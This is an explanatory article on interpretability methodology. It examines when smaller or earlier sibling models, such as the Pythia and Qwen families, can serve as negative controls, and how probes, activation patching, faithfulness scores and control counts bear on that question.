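# Using smaller or earlier sibling models as negative controls in interpretability

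## Sibling models, circuits and probes: the background

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers who find a mechanism in a large language model (the target model) often repeat the analysis on a sibling model, which is a smaller or earlier model of the same family. If the mechanism is missing there, they may treat the sibling as a negative control, a case in which the effect should be absent and a positive result would reveal an artifact of the method.

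Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, made this kind of comparison in Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They studied systems in which a model keeps notes about a user between conversations. In a step called Write, the model extracts a fact worth storing from what the user has said. In the Qwen-3 model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), they identified ten internal features that Write seemed to depend on. Switching these off changed the probability of the model's answer far more than switching off random features from the same layers, with a gap of 0.697 between the two effects. In the sibling with 0.6 billion parameters, the same procedure gave a gap of 0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mao and colleagues concluded that, among the sizes they tested, circuitry for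 the content of memories does not emerge until 4 billion parameters. Manage, the step that decides whether to add, update or delete a note, already had a detectable circuit at 0.6 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about planning ahead in the same family.

The contrast between 0.697 and 0.004 gives only limited support to the claim that the Write circuit is real and new at scale. A method that found circuits in any network should have found one in the small model too, but the null result is narrower than it looks. Mao and colleagues traced only cases that the model got right, so something in the small network had extracted the fact. They also held one of the two main parts of each layer fixed, and they say that "no detectable signal" covers only the pathway they traced. Switching off ten features may also be too few to reveal a circuit. In the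 8-billion model, the gap rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they switched off a hundred features instead of ten, and in the smallest model the candidate features were spread over ten layers. The small model may well do the same job in a way that this analysis could not detect.

### Inside a transformer

All the models discussed here are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The running example is the incomplete sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent reader completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it as a test case for explaining a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, and it has since become one of the most studied tasks in the field.

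A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Wang and colleagues used only names that are a single token. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines that vector. The length of the vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth.

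The residual stream is the running vector at a token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

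Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one position to another. A position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. In the example the model must make its prediction at the final "to", while "Mary" stands ten tokens back, so some head has to carry the name forward. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. (Mao and colleagues traced the MLPs and held attention fixed.)

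After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives probabilities. The usual measure for the example is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

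Model size matters little for this task. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested several models on completing such sentences, and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 0.99 while Llama-3.1 with 8 billion scored 0.71. A small sibling will therefore seldom be a case where the effect ought to be absent. It is more useful as a positive control, a case where the effect is known to be present and the analysis ought to find it.

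### Probes, patching and circuit discovery

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. One could record the residual stream at the final "to" for a few thousand sentences, label each by whether the indirect object came first or second in the opening clause, and fit a linear classifier to predict the label on new sentences. The language model stays unchanged. A probe's score, high or low, is not a safe guide to what information the activations contain. Researchers commonly take a high score to mean that the information is there in readable form and a low one to mean that it is absent or unusable, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. However, probes decode a good deal even from randomised networks, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples.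 A probe also detects only a correlation, so the activations may encode the order of the names even if no later layer uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce a behaviour. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, here the example and a corrupted version in which "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs the clean prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with the saved value. If the logit difference collapses, that activation was necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which ones suffice to restore the behaviour.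 If either of two heads can do the job alone, noising one changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either has an effect. If the job needs both heads, the pattern reverses. The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which components patching reveals. The corrupted prompt above changes both who the indirect object is and where it stands in the opening clause. Exchanging the two names throughout the sentence ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") also makes "John" the right answer but leaves the indirect object in second place, so patching reveals components that track the name and misses those that track its position.

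Circuit discovery uses many such interventions to find a circuit: a small subgraph of the model's components that reproduces its behaviour on a task when the rest is corrupted. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. The main line of the mechanism has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads steer later attention away from the repeated name.
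3. Name-mover heads, at the final position, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

They also found backup name-movers, which take over only when the regular ones are disabled. They did much of this work by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments systematically, testing the connections between components one by one and discarding those not needed for the task. Attribution patching, an alternative that takes less compute, uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *CircuitKIT*.

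The standard check on a finished circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's task performance that the circuit retains on its own. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component knocked out. If the whole network scored 3.5, the knocked-out one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9, faithfulness would be 0.8. That happens to be the threshold that Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, set for the circuits they compared across model sizes. The number depends on how one knocks a component out. Replacing its output with zero, with an average or with its value on another prompt can give different verdicts, and Seth and colleagues warn that the choice can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.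 Two faithfulness scores from different models are comparable only if the researcher made that choice the same way in both.

### Five kinds of sibling

A sibling model helps isolate a cause only to the extent that it resembles the target in everything but the suspected cause. Any other difference that could produce the observed contrast is a confound. The commonly used kinds of sibling differ a good deal in how many confounds they introduce.

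| Sibling | What differs from the target | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Width, depth, number and size of heads, often the learning rate | Corpus, data order, training length |
| Earlier checkpoint | Amount of training so far, learning rate at that moment | Architecture, initial weights, data order |
| Model before post-training | The later training stages | Architecture, the whole pretraining run |
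| Earlier release | Whatever the developer revised | Depends on the release |
| Same model, another seed | Initial weights, in some designs also the data order | Architecture, corpus, recipe, training length |

A "smaller" model can be narrower, shallower or both. According to the specifications in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers but differ in width (1,536 and 3,584), while the 32-billion version has 64 layers and a width of 5,120. The number of layers therefore cannot explain a difference in results between the two smaller versions, but it could explain a difference between either of them and the 32-billion version.

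A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Because it comes from the same run as the finished model, comparing the two avoids most confounds. One remaining confound is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment and which developers usually lower as the run proceeds. A checkpoint from halfway through the run therefore differs from a model that developers planned to train only that long.

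Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example answers and then on judgements of which answers are better. Some developers publish the model after each stage, so researchers can test at which stage a behaviour appeared. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several such chains, including OLMo-2-7B, which has a base model, two intermediate stages and a final instruct version. Comparing models from different families is a much weaker test. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found opposite patterns in two models of about 7 billion parameters, one with post-training and one without, but it leaves the cause open because the models also had different architectures and training corpora. It proposes comparing the base and instruct versions of a single model as a cleaner test.

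Earlier releases are the least predictable kind of sibling. A mild example is Pythia, a suite of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group retrained the whole suite after a preliminary release. Three of the original models had used batches (the amount of text per training step) twice as large as the others, and in the suite's two largest models the learning rate had fallen to zero instead of a tenth of its peak. The retraining removed both inconsistencies. EleutherAI had also renamed the models a little earlier, so the current 1.4B model was once called 1.3B, which can confuse anyone matching results from older papers.

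The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and, in some designs, its data order. Changing only the seed shows how much two models can differ without any intended difference. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia with nine further seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run gets sequences that occur in no other run, although the corpus is the same. The suite has no comparable set of seeds for the larger sizes because of the cost.

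### The Pythia suite

The Pythia suite is the usual choice for comparing sibling models because it varies size and training length while keeping most other things the same. The 2023 release has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained all of them on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, with the same data in the same order. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or just under 300 billion tokens. Each has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps. A second copy of the suite, trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, lets researchers vary the data while keeping the size fixed. EleutherAI later added two smaller models, with 14 and 31 million parameters.

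| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Width per head | Peak learning rate (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 3.0 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1.6 |
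| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1.2 |

Some pairs in this list make much better comparisons than others. The 31M and 70M models differ almost only in width, since they have the same depth, number of heads and peak learning rate. The 1.4B model is twice as wide as the 410M model, with the same depth and number of heads and a modest change in learning rate. Between the 70M and 12B models, everything in the table changes. Their difference in size is also larger than it appears going by the names, because much of a small model consists of the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out when measuring size. Without these tables, the 12B model is about 600 times as large as the 70M model, rather than about 170 times.

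*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes the 1B model from all comparisons across sizes, partly because EleutherAI trained it in a different number format from the rest after an instability late in its run. The 1B model also has only 16 layers, while the 410M and 1.4B models each have 24, and its heads are the widest in the suite. If an effect is present in those two models but missing in the 1B model, scale is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

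## What a null result in a sibling model can show

A negative control works because the investigator already knows what the result should be. In a laboratory, it is often a run of the experiment without the key ingredient. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their definition as two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the main result.

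The second condition is easy to miss. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a study of health records, compared people who had a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days of the month with people who had one on even-numbered days, with more than half a million in each group. The date cannot affect anyone's later health, so a difference between the groups would have pointed to a fault in the method. This control can catch mistakes in handling the data, but it can hardly catch confounding, because the two groups are alike in almost every other way, while the infected and the uninfected are not.

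A null result in a small sibling model can also be uninformative, because the sibling may not share the bias that the control is meant to detect. This risk is greater than in epidemiology, where researchers usually change the exposure or the outcome and keep the population, the records and the analysis. Using a sibling model keeps the question but changes the subject of the study, so there is much less reason to assume that the biases carry over. Even epidemiologists seldom defend that assumption. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

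### Four conditions for a sibling control

Lipsitch's two conditions for a negative control become independent absence and equal exposure when applied to sibling models. Two further conditions, sensitivity and matching, help prevent other misreadings of a null result.

1. **Independent absence:** something other than the tool under test shows that the sibling lacks the mechanism.
2. **Equal exposure:** an artifact that could have produced the finding in the target would be about as likely to appear in the sibling.
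3. **Sensitivity:** the same analysis, run on the same sibling, detects a mechanism that the sibling certainly has.
4. **Matching:** target and sibling do not differ in anything else that could explain the contrast.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers could tell without the scanner that this result was false, because the fish was dead. We can seldom be as certain that a sibling model lacks a mechanism. Sometimes the architecture rules one out, and a model whose training text ends before an event cannot have stored its outcome. Failure at the task is weaker evidence, since a model can contain the mechanism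 and still get the answer wrong for another reason. If the only evidence that the mechanism is absent is that the tool found nothing, using that result to validate the tool is circular.

Equal exposure often fails because a large model has more places to search. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant attention heads. Pythia's 70M model has 48 heads and the 12B model has 1,440. If the errors are independent, the test will flag at least one head in the small model 38% of the time and in the large one almost always. This difference alone could explain why a researcher found such a head at 12B and none at 70M. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) notes more generally that a small bias in the control can accompany a substantial one in the comparison of interest.

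Sensitivity matters because a null result has several possible causes. Bots and colleagues list an estimate too imprecise to show an effect, two biases that cancel out, and a control that shares too little of the bias. No finite sample can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so they advise researchers to decide beforehand what will count as null. For the Write circuit in Qwen-3, researchers could have required the whole confidence interval for the sibling's gap to lie below a tenth of the target's 0.697. "Not significantly different from zero" is a much weaker standard, and it gets easier to meet as the measurement gets noisier.

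A positive control can directly test whether a probe would have detected a signal if one were present. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, a study of vaccine safety monitoring, used 93 outcomes that no vaccine plausibly causes to measure false alarms. It then added effects of known size to some of these outcomes to measure how often the methods missed a real effect. One could do the same in a sibling model by adding a signal of known strength to its activations and checking whether the probe finds it.

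A natural positive control takes less work, but the sibling has to be competent enough to provide one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran circuit discovery on five Pythia models. The four larger ones answered at least 92.9% of the test cases correctly, but the 70M model answered only 30% to 67% correctly, so the study qualifies its results for that model. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the Manage circuit can serve as a positive control for the method Mao and colleagues used. It shows that the method can work in a network that small, but not that the method would have found a Write circuit there.

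Unlike equal exposure, which concerns errors of the method, matching concerns real differences between the models. A sibling trained on a different corpus may lack the mechanism, and the tool may report this correctly, but the difference in size may not be the reason. Matching is hard to combine with independent absence. Closely matched models, such as Pythia's 31M and 70M models, will probably share most mechanisms because they are so similar. The 12B model is much more likely to contain a mechanism that the 70M model lacks, but the two are poorly matched.

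### The four possible outcomes

With one target and one sibling, an analysis can come out in four ways.

| Target | Sibling | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Null | A mechanism that only the target has, if all four conditions hold | An artifact that grows with size, a tool too weak in the sibling, a difference in training |
| Positive | Positive | An artifact, if the sibling certainly lacks the mechanism; otherwise, perhaps a mechanism that both share | Which of the two it is, when nobody knows whether the sibling has the mechanism |
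| Null | Positive | A mechanism that the target has lost or implements differently | A tool too weak in the target, an artifact peculiar to the sibling |
| Null | Null | Absence in both, if a positive control succeeds in both | Whether the tool can detect the mechanism at all |

Positive results in both models can count as a failed control or a successful replication, depending on what the researcher believed about the sibling. Small models do indirect object identification well, so positive results on that task are naturally read as replication. For an ability that small models are thought to lack, the same results would cast doubt on the method. A researcher who chooses the interpretation after seeing the results can count any sibling result as support for the method, so researchers should record what they expect from the sibling before running the experiment.

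A positive result in the sibling and a null result in the larger target model do not necessarily mean that the larger model lost anything. If the larger model has more backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, disabling one head at a time could have a strong effect in the sibling and none in the target.

Researchers usually hope for the result in the first row of the table, and they can use it to argue for two different claims. The first is that the method doesn't find circuits everywhere, since it found one in the target but not in the sibling. The second is that the mechanism appears only at larger scale. The argument for the first claim assumes that the sibling lacks the mechanism and uses the null result as evidence that the method is reliable. The argument for the second assumes that the method is reliable and concludes that the sibling lacks the mechanism. The same null result can't establish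 both claims, because each argument assumes the other's conclusion.

The gap of 0.004 in the smallest Qwen-3 model is evidence that the tracing method does not invent circuits only if there is separate reason to think that this model has no Write circuit. Such a reason is hard to find, since the model extracted the fact in every case traced. The gap is evidence that the circuit is new at 4 billion parameters only if there is reason to think that the method would have detected the circuit in the smaller model. The claim about the method depends mainly on independent absence and equal exposure, while the claim about scale depends on sensitivity and matching.

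### A worked example with three hypotheses

A small calculation shows how much evidence a null result in a sibling provides. Suppose a researcher has a positive result in the target and considers three explanations: the mechanism exists only in the target, the method produces an artifact that is equally likely in both models, or the method produces an artifact that grows with model size. All three explanations predict the positive result equally well, so only the sibling's result can change their relative probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, and each explanation starts at one third.

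| Hypothesis | Chance of a positive target | Chance of a null sibling | Chance of both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism in the target only | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Artifact equally likely in both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Artifact that grows with size | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The null result in the sibling favours the mechanism over the equal artifact by 0.95 to 0.20, or almost five to one. It barely favours the mechanism over the growing artifact, at 0.95 to 0.90. Even though the control came out as the researcher hoped, the two artifacts together are still slightly more probable than the mechanism.

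A control of the target's own size is far more informative than additional small siblings, because the growing artifact should appear in it at full strength. If five small siblings all came out null, and their results were independent, the equal artifact would be almost ruled out, but the probability of the mechanism would still be only 0.57, with the growing artifact at 0.43. Suppose instead that the researcher adds to the single small sibling one control of the target's size, which certainly lacks the mechanism and in which either artifact would show up 80% of the time. If this control comes out null, the probability of the mechanism rises from 0.46 to 0.80. The usual candidate is a copy of the target with randomised weights, which works only if the artifact doesn't depend on training.

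An alternative to the claim about scale is that both models have the mechanism, but the tool is too weak to detect it in the sibling. If the tool would detect it there only 10% of the time, the probability of a null result under this alternative is 0.90, so the result again barely counts against it. If a positive control shows that the tool would detect a mechanism of that kind 80% of the time, that probability falls to 0.20 and the null result becomes informative.

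### How many control models a test needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a formal test for such comparisons. The researcher builds B null models, which keep the target's architecture but disrupt the computation under study, and runs the full analysis on each. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the target's) / (B + 1).

If the target were drawn from the same distribution as the null models, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 results. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a rank at least as high as the one observed. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains that the extra 1 in the numerator counts the target as one of the draws.

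With a single control model, the p-value can never fall below 1/2, however large the contrast. The minimum is about 0.048 with twenty null models and 0.0099 with a hundred. Leaving out the extra 1 gives p = 0 when none of the controls match the target, but it also raises the false positive rate. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that with twenty draws and a threshold of 0.05, the rate becomes 2 in 21, nearly double what was intended. By the same formula, a researcher with one control would get a false positive half the time. The error gets worse when a study tests many items at once. Phipson and Smyth describe a search through 30,000 genes with a thousand permutations for each, where leaving out the 1 yields about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. A search through thousands of features in a language model runs the same risk.

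Collecting more siblings does not solve the problem, because the formula assumes independent random draws from a distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Models in a family violate this assumption because they share a corpus and often its order, a developer picked their sizes, and the researcher may have picked among them after seeing some results. If someone compares Pythia's 12B model with the nine smaller ones, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1, and the formula gives that value for any quantity that is highest in the largest model, including the model's width.

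Retraining one model with new seeds comes closer to drawing models at random. But the reseeded Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues are ordinary trained models, which may well contain the mechanism. Comparing them shows how much a result varies between runs, but little about what the method returns when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partially trained checkpoints among its possible null models, along with randomised weights and shuffled labels, and stresses that each is suited to a different question. It does not list smaller models.

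Epidemiologists also use large numbers of controls to estimate how far results stray from zero when no effect exists. They then judge the main result against that spread, rather than asking whether one control is exactly null. According to Bots and colleagues, the original publication on this method used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another, and the method works only if the controls reflect the biases of the main comparison. An interpretability researcher could follow this approach without a sibling by running the analysis on the target model for many properties it cannot represent, which would keep model size the same in every run.

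### The case of one-layer transformers

Independent evidence that a sibling model lacks a mechanism is strongest when the model's architecture cannot implement it. The best-known case concerns induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of the token that begins "Dursley", even if the story goes on to say "Mrs Potter".

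The standard circuit needs two heads in different layers. A head weights earlier positions by comparing a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called the key. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from that information. The query from the new "Mrs" therefore matches the key at the position after the old "Mrs", and the head copies the token there. In a model with a single attention layer, all heads run in parallel on the same token vectors, so no head can use what another has written. We therefore know from the design alone, without running any detection tool, that such a model can't contain this circuit.

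One-layer models rely on cruder methods than induction. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to statistics on pairs of adjacent tokens plus "skip-trigrams", in which the current token and a token from anywhere earlier in the text together change the odds of the next one. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they seemed plausible. This copying can resemble induction. For example, if "Ralph" appeared earlier in the text as a single token, a one-layer head can predict "alph" after the fragment "R". A loose test for induction, such as whether repeated words get easier to predict, might therefore come out positive in a one-layer model.

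Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They fed each model a repeated sequence of random tokens, and counted a head as an induction head only if it attended to the token after the earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit. Plausibility doesn't help with random tokens. Such heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in models with more than one layer, but never appeared in the one-layer model. This is about as good a check on the test as a sibling control can provide, because the heads were certain to be absent from the one-layer model and the test found none.

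Olsson and colleagues also wanted to support a larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the deeper models, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 as the induction heads formed. In the one-layer model, it stayed small. They call this contrast "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. The one-layer model would also lack any other mechanism that needs two layers. So although it fully satisfies independent absence, it fails on matching.

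Their solution was to build a better-matched pair. They changed the attention heads so that each key became a mixture of the key at its own position and the key at the position before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where α is a number that each head learns and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This supplies the one ingredient that the induction circuit otherwise needs a second layer for. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than before. The modified one-layer model works as a positive control for the ordinary one, with the same depth and a single added ingredient. It shows that the measure can register in-context learning in so shallow a network, and it makes the lack of general composition between layers a less likely explanation for the original null. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language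 Modeling* (2024) also proposes a slight change to attention that would let a single layer perform induction, so the absence holds only for standard attention.

It also holds only for the standard circuit. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that for one layer to solve the task by any method, the number of heads times the width times the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The proof models the task as communication between Alice, who holds a list of symbols, and Bob, who needs to recover one of them. One layer of attention compresses Alice's list into a fixed-size summary for each head, and for Bob to always succeed, the summaries together must be as long as the list. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only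 logarithmically with input length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to patterns in which several preceding tokens have to match.

For models of ordinary size, the theorem excludes less than the title suggests. A one-layer model with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has a product of 147,456, far more than the 512 tokens of the texts that Olsson and colleagues used, so the theorem does not rule out such a model solving the task at that length by some other route. The evidence that it did not learn to do so comes from experiments.

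The argument from architecture does not apply to every task that a larger model solves with several layers. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small uses heads in several layers. But *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a toy model with one layer and two heads on the task, and both heads came to attend most strongly to the correct name in the opening clause. Having only one layer therefore rules out the circuit in GPT-2 small but not the behaviour. Published model families rarely include a model shallow enough to rule out even the circuit, since the smallest Pythia model has six layers.

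## How width and depth change probes and similarity scores

Architecture can seldom rule a mechanism out, so most comparisons between published siblings measure both models with the same tool. But the tool changes with model size. A probe on Pythia's 12B model takes 5,120 numbers as input at each token, while a probe on the 70M model takes 512. A researcher who reports the best layer has 36 to choose from in the large model and six in the small one. Either difference can make the results differ even when the two models represent a property equally well.

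### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property is trained to separate all the positive items from all the negative ones with a flat boundary. It can do this even for random labels if there are enough dimensions. For example, there are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square as positive or negative, and a straight line can separate the two groups in 14 of them. In the other two, the labels alternate around the square. If one corner is moved out of the plane, a flat boundary in three dimensions can separate the groups in all 16.

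Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For n points in d dimensions, without accidental alignments such as three points on one line, a boundary through the origin can separate

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

of the 2^n possible labellings. An intercept, which lets the boundary miss the origin, counts as one more dimension, so the square gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The geometry is much older. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with proving the underlying theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826. When n is large, the share of labellings that a probe can separate is close to

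Φ((2d − n) / √n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is a rearranged form of the approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The share is one half when there are twice as many items as dimensions, and it changes steeply around that point.

Suppose a researcher trains probes on 1,200 items. Pythia-70M has a width of 512, so its halfway point is 1,024 items. The formula gives Φ(−5.1), which means a probe could perfectly fit only about 2 in 10 million random labellings. Pythia-160M, the next model up in the suite, has a width of 768 and a halfway point of 1,536 items. The formula gives Φ(9.7), which means a probe would fail to fit fewer than one random labelling in a billion billion. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be strong evidence that the labels follow some pattern in the 70M model's activations,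 but it would be no evidence of such a pattern in the 160M model or any larger one.

The step is this sharp only for a perfect fit. A least-squares probe gets about Φ(√(d / (n − d))) of random training labels right, which is 81% at width 512 and 91% at width 768, so the narrower probe also memorises a great deal.

### Why held-out accuracy can be too high or too low

Cover's count applies only to the probe's training items. If the labels are random and the test items have nothing in common with the training items, held-out accuracy averages 50% at any width. Most researchers report held-out accuracy, so the count alone doesn't discredit their results. But width can still bias held-out accuracy in either direction.

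The downward bias comes from having to estimate more numbers with the same data. Suppose that a property shifts the activations along one direction by a distance s, forwards for positive items and backwards for negative ones, and that every dimension also carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that knew the direction would be right with probability Φ(s), or 84% of the time if s is 1. A probe that has to estimate the direction, by averaging n labelled examples, picks up a little noise from every dimension. Its expected accuracy is roughly

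Φ(s² / √(s² + d/n)).

With 1,200 training items and s = 1, the expected probe accuracy is 80% at width 512 and 67% at width 5,120. The larger model looks worse even though the signal is equally strong in both. This bias works against a claim that only the larger model has the property, so a positive result is more convincing. The bias is a bigger problem when the sibling scores higher than the target, because the researcher may conclude that the larger model has lost something.

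Held-out accuracy is too high when memorising the training items also helps on the test items. Suppose a researcher assigns random labels to 1,200 names, trains a probe on sentences with those names, and tests it on new sentences with the same names. A probe that has memorised each name's label will still do well. Memorising is easier with the wider model, so its probe will tend to score higher even though neither model represents anything that corresponds to the labels.

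### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this kind of memorisation. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

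| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are practically tied on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by more than 21 points on the control task, so it could have reached its 97.3% on the real task largely by memorising words. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

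Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The layers have the same width and the probe had the same settings, so the difference must come from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Two siblings could differ in the same way, so a control task run only on the target can't show how much the probe memorises in the sibling.

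Selectivity can also mislead when comparing models. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that a random tag is still a function of the word, and the activations encode the word. If a larger model encodes words more distinctly, its control accuracy rises and its selectivity falls, even if the probe is no worse. Reporting both accuracies for each model is therefore safer than reporting only the difference.

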